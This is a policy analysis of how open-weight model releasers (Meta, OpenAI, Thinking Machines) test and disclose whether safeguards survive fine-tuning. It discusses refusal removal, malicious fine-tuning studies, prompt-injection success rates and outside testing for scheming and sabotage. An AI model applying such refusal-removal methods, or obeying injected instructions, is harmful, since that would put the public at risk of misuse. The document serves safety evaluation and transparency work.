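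Partnership on AI concludes that the public has more information than ever about AI use and possible effects on jobs, but doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Companies report sexual images of children that users upload or generate, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. This gap makes it hard to check a releaser's account of residual risk, and it also affects estimates of marginal risk. For example, if a model card warns that a modified copy could write scam messages, nobody can later find out how often scammers used one.

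Companies that host their own models can study usage without compromising privacy, but releasers of open models don't have that option. PAI found that the guidance on reporting the impacts of open models is hard to implement, which reduces reporting. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, which the same two authors, Pratt and Tanjaya, wrote in 2025, had similarly found little evidence that anyone tracked the use of open models and shared the results.

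Pratt and Tanjaya suggest several ways for a releaser to learn how its models are used. It could survey users or put identifying marks in the models. Application developers could also collect usage data and pass it to the releaser, which would publish the totals. Each method has gaps. For example, scammers are unlikely to answer a survey, and identifying marks may not survive changes to the model. Collecting feedback is easier, and Pratt and Tanjaya cite Meta's feedback form for Llama as an example.

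It would be unfair to judge releasers as harshly for lacking usage data as for lacking a removal test. They need other people's cooperation to collect usage data on an open model, but they can test their own weights before release.

### Why so few releasers report removal tests

Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the blanks in their table: developers don't use these practices, they use them without documenting them, or effective methods don't exist yet. Their evidence can't show which is right. Researchers have suggested several reasons why a company might skip a removal test or keep the result private.

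One obstacle to testing every way of removing a model's safeguards is the amount of computation required, which Casper and colleagues call prohibitive. Testers who use fine-tuning can vary the size of each adjustment to the weights, the number of steps, the training method and the data. Trying every combination of five settings for each of these would take 625 runs. Attackers can also weaken safeguards without fine-tuning, by merging models, compressing them or deleting parts of them.

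But they estimate that a single attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba could easily afford a modest test, even with the added cost of measuring what the model can do afterwards. Cost can explain why nobody has published a complete test, but it doesn't explain well why nine of the ten entries are blank.

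Cost doesn't explain the lack of disclosure about training data very well either. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

There is better evidence that the lack of a standard contributes. Casper and colleagues found no established procedure for removal tests, and they consider two recent sets of testing tools incomplete. Researchers also don't agree on what to measure. Those who design defences often report the number of harmful training examples a model withstood, in the thousands, while the several hundred steps mentioned above count adjustments to the model. One step can use many examples, so an adopter can't compare the two numbers without knowing how the testers ran the training.

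Pratt and Tanjaya describe a similar problem with information after release, where organizations without agreed responsibilities end up "finger-pointing". Transformer observes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations, and that without a universal standard the public has to trust their judgement. A standard would make results easier to compare, but a company can describe what it tried without one, as OpenAI did when it published its tests of gpt-oss.

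A stronger explanation may be that releasers face no penalty for leaving the information out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which covers AI developers in general, reports from interviews that companies often give disclosure low priority unless it affects product adoption or regulatory compliance. Stanford CRFM's Transparency Index is consistent with this. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average about five times as many points as the other nine for transparency about how they build their models. Business customers may ask more questions, though the companies also differ in other ways.

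Both kinds of pressure are weaker for open releases. Someone who downloads a free model has no contract to negotiate, and the US government asks little. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion piece from August 2026, notes that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 also reached the list of most downloaded models although their developers mentioned none of the five practices, so a developer can omit all five and still attract many users. This doesn't prove that adopters ignore documentation, because the list has no unpopular models for comparison.

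Releasers may also worry that candor will make them look worse than their competitors. If two models' refusals are equally easy to remove, and only one developer reports that an engineer removed them in two hours, journalists will probably write about that developer. Pratt and Tanjaya list fear of legal and market scrutiny and protection of trade secrets among the barriers to disclosure. They studied impacts after release, so their work supports this explanation only by analogy.

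Casper and colleagues add that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to outside safety researchers, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. These developers might want to avoid embarrassing results, or their lawyers might just be cautious. None of these reviewers measured whether companies lose users by being honest about safeguards. The one clear example, gpt-oss-120b, suggests that they don't have to. It had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face after OpenAI published its removal tests. But OpenAI is unusually well known, and its tests supported the decision to release, so a smaller company with a worse result might fare differently.

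Hosting sites could reduce this disadvantage by displaying "no removal test reported" beside every model that lacks a published result. Releasers with poor results would then have less reason to withhold them, because users would notice the omission.

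## Meta's disclosures from Llama 3 to Muse Glimmer

In a March 2024 comment to NTIA, Meta (2024) suggested a similar label, which hosting services could use to tell users whether a model, open or closed, had met industry-accepted benchmarks. Meta has released open-weight models both before and after the guidance appeared, and it helped write some of that guidance. It can afford any of the tests that PAI and NIST describe, so its documents are a good indication of what a large company publishes by choice when it releases a model.

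### Meta's part in PAI's work

Harrison Rudolph of Meta was in the working group for PAI's 2023 guidance. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research and vice-chair of PAI's board, endorsed the guidance. Five months later, Meta recommended it to NTIA several times and called it the most comprehensive self-regulatory approach to AI so far.

One of these recommendations doesn't fit Meta's own practice well. When NTIA asked what should count as "widely available" weights, Meta proposed PAI's combination of a frontier model and open access, and added that PAI had advice on releasing such models safely. PAI advises restricting access to these models at first. It also classes Llama as "Advanced" rather than frontier, so Meta's definition would probably have excluded the models Meta was releasing.

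Meta had released some models in stages. It gave the first Llama to researchers before offering a later version under a commercial licence. It published a demo and a paper for Audiobox, a speech generator that people could use to impersonate others, but let only a small group of researchers use the model itself. It also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

### What Meta told NTIA about testing

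Meta wrote that it was "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks" for open models. Researchers did not yet agree on how to measure some risks, and Meta expected that mandatory benchmarks would soon be out of date and would differ between jurisdictions. It wanted NIST to standardise the tests first. These are reasonable objections to a legal requirement in 2024, but they don't explain why a company would withhold the results of tests it had already chosen to run.

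Meta acknowledged in its comment that a skilled developer with enough resources could remove the safeguards built into an open model. It also said it focused on assessing models before release because it knew of no way to regain control of published weights that a determined attacker couldn't overcome. It advised giving testers the weights when they imitate determined attackers, since such attackers are likely to have them. These statements make a good case for testing whether safeguards can be removed, but Meta did not promise to run such tests.

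For Llama 2, Meta described testing in which more than 350 people, including outside contractors, tried to get harmful answers from the model by asking hypothetical questions, misspelling words or drawing out the conversation. About 2,500 hackers also tested it alongside other companies' models at the DEF CON conference in 2023. Such testing does not show how a copy would behave after somebody retrained it. Meta also mentioned tests of whether Llama 2 could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, but did not give the results in the comment.

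### The Seoul commitments

Two months after writing to NTIA, Meta and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The commitments are voluntary and cover the most capable general-purpose models. Each company promised to assess the risks of such a model before deploying it, to define the level at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below that level. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

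Under the commitments, risk assessments should consider how well safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. Removing an open model's refusals is among the most foreseeable kinds of misuse, so a company that took this provision seriously would test for it. The companies also promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. That exception is broad, and each company decides for itself when it applies.

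### Llama 3

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, in July. Its paper on the models describes two uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a harmful task.

The cyber study had 62 volunteers from Meta, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. They first attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, then a different attack of similar difficulty using the internet and Llama 3. Meta found no significant improvement in either group. With 31 people in each, the study could have detected a large effect but might easily have missed a small one.

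In the chemical and biological study, pairs of people with little or moderate training had six hours to plan a fictional attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3. Subject-matter experts judged the plans, and Meta again reported no significant uplift. It described the design in some detail but gave the conclusion without the pairs' scores, so readers can't tell whether the two groups performed almost identically or the study was too small to detect a difference.

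These are still the most informative tests of misuse that Meta published for any of the releases discussed here, because they measured what people could do with the model. But neither study measured how much work it takes to undo the model's refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) write in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that, to their knowledge, Meta's risk evaluations of Llama models did not include any attempt to remove the safeguards.

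### Meta's framework and Llama 4

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit, and so met the Seoul deadline. The framework covers catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons, and sorts models into three levels:

- A "critical" model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. Meta would stop developing it.
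- A "high" model would give significant help towards such a scenario without making it possible. Meta would not release it.
- A "moderate" model would give no significant help, and Meta could release it with suitable safeguards.

These levels depend on uplift, so readers need uplift test results to check Meta's classification. Llama 4, released two months later, was the first chance to see how much Meta would publish.

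Meta published less for Llama 4 than for Llama 3. On chemical and biological weapons, the Llama 4 model card mentions expert-designed evaluations and further red teaming but gives no results. On cyber risk, Meta listed the abilities it had tested, such as automating attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes, but gave no scores to support that conclusion. The card also reports no removal test.

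Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that Meta "generally does not report quantitative dangerous capabilities estimates" for Llama, and that it reports evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats without giving the methods or results. This description fits the Llama 4 card well but is slightly unfair to the Llama 3 paper, which explains its method.

### Muse Glimmer

In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not publish. It returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face announced in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer is meant for agents, programs that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, and it can run offline on a good home computer. RAND's count of 37 model families stopped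 in April, so it does not include Muse Glimmer.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* is the model card for the compressed versions of Muse Glimmer, which were downloaded about 137,000 times in a month. Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower" and supports this with scores on six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The card compares Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size, from Google and Alibaba, and with the much larger Kimi K3.

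| Model | WMDP (biology) | WMDP (chemistry) | ProtocolQA | VCT | HPCT | MBCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 86.5% | 75.2% | 80.2% | 37.0% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.9% | 80.5% | 75.8% | 43.5% | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 84.8% | 74.8% | 69.1% | 33.7% | 48.7% | 45.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.1% | 84.2% | 81.9% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 58.9% |

Muse Glimmer scores highest of the three smaller models on two of the six benchmarks, but lower than Kimi K3 on all of them. Meta concludes that the model is unlikely to "materially enable new threats". This is a fairly good argument about marginal risk, because anyone who wants this kind of help can already download Kimi K3. But it doesn't show how much help a misuser could get from Muse Glimmer itself. A second set of tests covered the obstacles that usually stop real attackers. That is closer to what readers need to know, but the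 card gives only the resulting rating and refers readers to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* for the method.

Meta did not separately assess Muse Glimmer for cyber risk or loss of control. It marks both ratings "inferred", on the grounds that Muse Spark 1.0 received the same ratings and Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker. Disclosing this is better than letting readers assume there was a test. But the inference is only safe if the Muse Spark ratings describe what that model could do without safeguards. If they relied on protections Meta controls on its own servers, such as filters or the power to close accounts, they don't carry over to a model that people run at home. Meta should also have tested Muse Glimmer for cyber risk because it advertises the model as a coding agent and reports that it solved 76% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

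The card is more open elsewhere, where Meta reports two safety benchmarks on which Muse Glimmer did worse than Google's Gemma 4. Attackers who hid instructions in the material an agent was reading succeeded 28.4% of the time with Muse Glimmer, compared with 25.6% for Gemma 4 and 40.3% for Qwen3.6. On a test of whether the model shares private information inappropriately, Muse Glimmer had a violation rate of 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for Gemma 4 and 53.4% for Qwen3.6. Both results are useful to adopters who plan to let the model read their email.

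The results for ordinary chatbot use are harder to apply to the released model. Meta tested systems that combined the model with filters for requests and answers, but the files it released under the Muse Glimmer name don't include a filter. Someone who downloads only those files gets less protection than the tested systems provided.

### Residual risk and removability on the Muse Glimmer card

In the section on limitations, Meta warns that the model "carries known and unknown risks" and that no testing could cover every situation. It then lists faults an honest user might run into: inaccurate or biased answers, mistakes in long tasks, and weaker performance in some languages. Apart from the ratings, Meta does not describe what a malicious user could do with the model, before or after removing its refusals.

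All the safeguards listed on the card come from training. Meta showed the model examples of safe behaviour, rewarded it for following safety policies, and used synthetic data to teach it to handle private information carefully. The card does not mention removing dangerous chemistry or biology from the original training data, a safeguard that would be harder to undo. It also does not mention a test of whether the safeguards can be removed, or include a warning to adopters that further training can weaken the model's refusals. Meta told the US government in 2024 that people could remove such protections, so it could have included a sentence about this on the card.

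Compression can also weaken refusals. Meta tested its two compressed versions on 15 common benchmarks and reports that accuracy fell by 0.2% in one and 1% in the other. It gives no equivalent figure for refusals, although it could have run the same safety tests on the compressed models with little extra work.

### Tools and guides for developers

Despite these gaps, Meta has given adopters documentation and safety tools. It released Llama 2 with a model card, a research paper, a guide to responsible use and a policy listing prohibited uses. In December 2023 it began Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools that includes Llama Guard, a content filter, and CyberSecEval, which tests models for cybersecurity risks. Meta used CyberSecEval on its own coding model before release. PAI later named Purple Llama in its checklist for open models as an example of the tools a releaser can offer.

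The table sets Meta's own descriptions of Llama 2 and Muse Glimmer against some of PAI's baseline practices for an "Advanced" open model.

| PAI's baseline practice | Llama 2, in Meta's 2024 comment | Muse Glimmer, on its card |
|---|---|---|
| Explain intended uses, limitations and safe development | Met, with a card, a paper and a guide | Met, with advice to add guardrails and human approval for irreversible actions |
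| Publish a licence prohibiting harmful uses | Met | Doubtful: Apache 2.0 has no such prohibition, though Meta has a separate usage policy |
| Use both internal and external red teaming | Met | No outside testers mentioned |
| Publish test methods, results and gaps | Partly met | Partly met, with scores for biology and chemistry but none for cyber risk |
| Test whether users can circumvent safety features after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
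| Provide a channel for feedback | Met | Met |

Many programmers denied that Llama was open source because of its licence restrictions, whereas Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence. PAI warned in 2024 that use restrictions in licences conflict with open-source norms and may push people towards other models. A ban in a licence would not stop a criminal, so adopters probably lose little by the change to Apache 2.0, but a releaser that makes the change no longer fully follows PAI's 2023 baseline.

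Llama Guard and similar tools meet PAI's request for help to adopters without making a model's safeguards any harder to remove.

### Whether Meta kept its promises

Meta published its framework on time, which was the most specific promise it made in Seoul. It also assessed Llama 4 before release, as promised. It was less clearly open about how it applied the framework, because the Llama 4 card lacks the results needed to check the classification. Meta could claim the exception for information that increases risk, but a benchmark score in biology or chemistry gives an attacker very little, and Meta published six such scores for Muse Glimmer the following year.

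When Meta released Muse Glimmer, it was using a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta states that the model falls outside that framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, and that the company assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". The Seoul commitments probably don't cover a small model behind the state of the art either, so the release broke neither promise. Meta published more numbers on biology and chemistry for Muse Glimmer than it had for Llama 4, when the promises did apply.

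The framework defines "frontier" by comparison with Meta's best model. Each time Meta improves its closed model, it can therefore release a stronger open one without the framework applying, even if the open model is more dangerous than anything Meta has released before. Meta's voluntary assessment reduces this problem for now, but Meta is not obliged to repeat it.

Meta may not be able to use the same reasoning for its next open release. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Meta also plans to publish an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta could hardly call that model non-frontier for being weaker than Muse Spark, and it would have much less reason to infer the cyber rating from a model available only through Meta.

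## OpenAI's gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' Inkling

OpenAI and Thinking Machines have each published an argument that their weights were safe to release, based partly on tests of copies of the models that don't refuse requests. Meta's model cards contain no such argument, and few developers report such tests. OpenAI published its argument in August 2025 for its two gpt-oss models, and Thinking Machines published one in July 2026 for Inkling. The two companies reached similar conclusions, but OpenAI described its evidence in much more detail.

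### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Both handle only text, and the larger has about 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing or to do more harm.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out how harmful a modified copy of gpt-oss could be. All five authors worked at OpenAI. They removed the larger model's refusals and fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they called "malicious fine-tuning". In biology, they compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and a non-refusing version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. In cybersecurity, they compared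 it only with o3.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" criticises earlier open releases, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating harm from how readily the released model refuses harmful requests. This is a little unfair to Llama 3, since Meta also measured whether the model helped people plan attacks, although those studies did not use a modified copy of the model either.

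The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues describe the training only in outline and did not release the modified weights. They thought the benefits of being open about the study outweighed the small help it gave attackers.

OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to "High", a level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" (help they could not have got otherwise) towards making a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

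### Results in biology and cybersecurity

Four tests in biology produced the main results. The table combines what Wallace and colleagues report with the expert scores on the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
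| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

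On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the modification it beat the experts.

The one-point lead over o3 is less certain, because o3 ranks first on that test in OpenAI's model card. The difference may be because Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the released one.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

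OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The result was disappointing, since gpt-oss still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This doesn't contradict the better results other researchers have had with filtering, because halving the material is much milder than removing a whole subject. But adopters who read only that OpenAI filtered the data might expect more protection than it gave.

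The extra training did little to improve cybersecurity performance. The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the modified copy scored three percentage points below o3. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the score, but none added more than four points. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

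OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, without significantly advancing it. They write that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

### What outside reviewers could and couldn't examine

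Before running the final tests, OpenAI asked three outsiders to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It gave them a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and preliminary results from a modified copy of o4-mini. They could also question the authors for an hour.

According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider recommendations only if they concerned additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 working days. An earlier version of the instructions had also covered safeguards. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

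The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, which made the simulated attack stronger, and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures not available online. It also separated the questions a model refused from those it could not answer. These changes made the study harder to dismiss.

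METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR's own tally comes to eight.

OpenAI declined three of the highly urgent recommendations, including one to compare gpt-oss with the publicly available versions of closed models, scoring each refusal as zero. OpenAI replied that the comparison would not have shown much because closed models rarely refused the harmless-looking questions in most of its tests. That is a fair point about those tests, but it also means they are a poor measure of how much a closed model's safeguards would hinder a real attacker.

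The most important information OpenAI withheld was its definition of High. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed, and OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

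METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions. However, it removed a reference, in its discussion of the missing criteria, to differences between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that the versions differed but not how.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also went through academic review later, and is listed among the 2026 posters at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers could judge the method, but they had no more access to the thresholds than other readers.

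### Does the argument support release?

OpenAI argues that a strong attacker could not bring gpt-oss up to High, and that people could already download models nearly as capable. This supports the release only if High is a sensible limit, the comparisons are fair, and real attackers won't do much better than OpenAI did.

The limit is the hardest of these to check. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI's finding that o3 was below High, like its finding about gpt-oss, therefore seems to have depended heavily on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a ProtocolQA score of 55%, just above the experts, would have made the modified gpt-oss High and stopped the release.

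gpt-oss may also have been close to the High threshold. In July 2025, a few weeks before the release, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. High is defined by what novices can do with the model's help, but most of the tests are harmless substitutes that measure what the model knows. OpenAI did not report a study of people using gpt-oss, although Meta had reported one for Llama 3.

The comparison with o3 shows how capable gpt-oss is, but not how much risk OpenAI added by publishing the weights. Wallace and colleagues tested o3 with its refusals removed, to represent an attacker who gets past all of its protections, for example by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. The comparison therefore leaves out how much those protections would hinder a real attacker.

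OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models was unfavorable to its own model in one respect, because OpenAI did not retrain the other models or give them the same tools. They would probably have scored higher with similar treatment, so the true gap is probably smaller than the measured one.

But the gap was widest on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin even before the malicious fine-tuning. This test matters most because weakness at troubleshooting seemed to keep o3 below High. Web access may account for part of the lead, although the test's procedures are not online.

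The timing of other releases also helped OpenAI. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the modified model generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI concluded that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. If those two models had come out a month later, the same gpt-oss weights would have looked like a bigger advance over existing models.

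Wallace and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up in this way, and advise releasers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

The simulated attacker was strong by the standards of August 2025, since very few criminals have a million dollars of computing or access to a leading AI company's training methods. Still, "worst-case" is too strong a term for the results. Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have missed the model's full ability, including small training sets, simple tools, and no attempt to restore knowledge removed by filtering. Many of the model's failures in cybersecurity were general, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches, and future attackers might learn to correct them.

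OpenAI also had only a few weeks to work on the weights, while attackers can work on them for years. METR adds that its instructions left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. They also left out accidental routes to harm, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own research and publishes the result.

The marginal risk of gpt-oss falls as better open models appear, because attackers have less reason to choose it, but its absolute risk may rise as people find better ways to modify it. OpenAI's conclusion was probably reasonable when it was published. The main reservation is that OpenAI did not disclose the threshold. A company releasing a stronger model in 2026 can use the same method but has to run its own tests.

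### The two questions Thinking Machines asks

Thinking Machines followed much of this approach the next year and credits OpenAI's work on fine-tuning and safety. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded the company in February 2025. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), published on 15 July, announced its first open-weight model, which has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and sound. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July.

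Thinking Machines explained its reasoning a day later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), 16 days after Inkling's weights became public.

Thinking Machines supports open weights because they let people adapt a model to their own work and prevent expertise from concentrating in a few companies. But it opposes releasing weights "indiscriminately". Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that, according to Anthropic, found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Defenders could use such a model to fix software, but attackers could exploit the flaws before everyone had installed the fixes.

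The company therefore asks before a release whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready. Safety depends on which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. Readiness depends on whether organizations can repair their systems in time or catch an attack in progress, and whether researchers have developed tools to help them.

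Asking about the ecosystem is a useful addition, because the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on the defences in place. Thinking Machines concludes that a model too risky to publish today might be safe to publish later, but it has no way yet to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. For Inkling, the company mostly set this question aside, reasoning that neither version was among the most capable models, and focused on whether releasing the weights would add to the risk from existing open models.

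Thinking Machines also accepts that a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals. It considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its accessibility, or how easily it can be customised might make existing harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk and listed this as a limitation.

Inkling is much harder to run than gpt-oss. Even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised processors, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes and gpt-oss-20b on a computer with 16. Inkling is therefore too large for home computers, though people can use it through companies that host it.

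### The tests and results for Inkling

Thinking Machines tested both versions itself, gave outsiders early access, and ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. The outside testing was broader than OpenAI's. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage by the model.

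Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, general misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages. In each area, it found results in line with other open models.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) provides much less evidence. It gives scores for two safety benchmarks, both of which measure how the unmodified model responds to requests. StrongREJECT uses known tricks for getting past refusals. FORTRESS has a set of adversarial requests and a set of harmless ones that resemble them. A model does well on the harmless set by answering. The table shows some of the card's scores, along with scores for Inkling-Small from the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

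| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

Inkling has the highest adversarial score of the six open models on its model card, and it refuses few harmless requests. StrongREJECT is nearly useless for comparing these models because they all score about the same on it, including two that are 60 points apart on FORTRESS.

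Neither benchmark measures what a copy of the model would do with its refusals removed. Thinking Machines writes on the card that its assessment of weapons and hacking included such copies, which it calls "refusal-suppressed variants", to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The card gives no scores for these variants or for any other test of dangerous abilities, only the conclusion that Inkling "did not present risk of material uplift" beyond what open models already provided.

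Thinking Machines' claim about marginal risk is hard to check because, in Inkling's card, the company doesn't name the open models it used for comparison in biology, say whether it also removed their refusals, or report how close the results were. OpenAI's paper shows that gpt-oss was clearly ahead of other open models on one biology test, so readers can decide how much that matters.

The card has other weaknesses. In his blog post *Inkling*, Willison (2026) called it much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies, and he found almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data. Thinking Machines writes on the card that preparing the data "may include" filtering for safety, but it doesn't name any subject it removed. In its later explanation, the company calls removing dangerous knowledge from training data an open research question, partly because a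 capable model might work out the missing material itself.

### Staged release in practice

Thinking Machines wants to release future models in stages, as PAI advised for frontier models. Open weights would come last and would not follow automatically. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

A staged release gives defenders early access so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it into protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. Monitored public access would let the company see how people try to misuse the model while there is still time to intervene.

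One weakness of PAI's advice on staged release is that the early stages mostly show how a model behaves with its safeguards on. Thinking Machines partly solves this with Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. Customers can retrain a model, but the weights stay on the company's servers, so it can monitor their work, keep some protections in place and end their access. The company acknowledges that Tinker allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, but argues that it is less risky than publishing the weights. A customer who wants to remove refusals might avoid a monitored service, so a few months without incident on Tinker would be weaker evidence of safety than deliberately removing the refusals and testing the model.

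Thinking Machines also earns money from Tinker, which gives it a commercial reason to keep a model there until the tests are finished. This might help the middle stage last, but it could also tempt the company to leave a model on Tinker for longer than safety requires.

In practice, the stages have been short. Thinking Machines made Inkling's weights available on the day it announced the model, although the outside testers had seen it earlier. Inkling-Small came closer to the plan. The company previewed it on 15 July, said it would release the weights after testing, and did so 15 days later.

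The clearest example is Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines launched in November 2026. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the company at first offered the model only through Tinker, citing its own July plan as the reason. It intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete.

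Waiting for testers to finish before publishing a model is better than testing it afterwards. But a company that names the week of release before the tests are finished evidently expects to pass them, and it would find it harder to stop the release once customers have planned around the date. A week is also very little time for defenders to learn from the model and repair their systems. That may not matter much for a model near the level of existing open ones, but it would matter a great deal for one like Claude Mythos Preview.

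Thinking Machines acknowledges that its plan is incomplete. It has not settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should cause a pause, or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. It promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. Until it publishes one, outsiders can see when a model moves to the next stage but can't check whether the move was justified.

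### How the two disclosures compare

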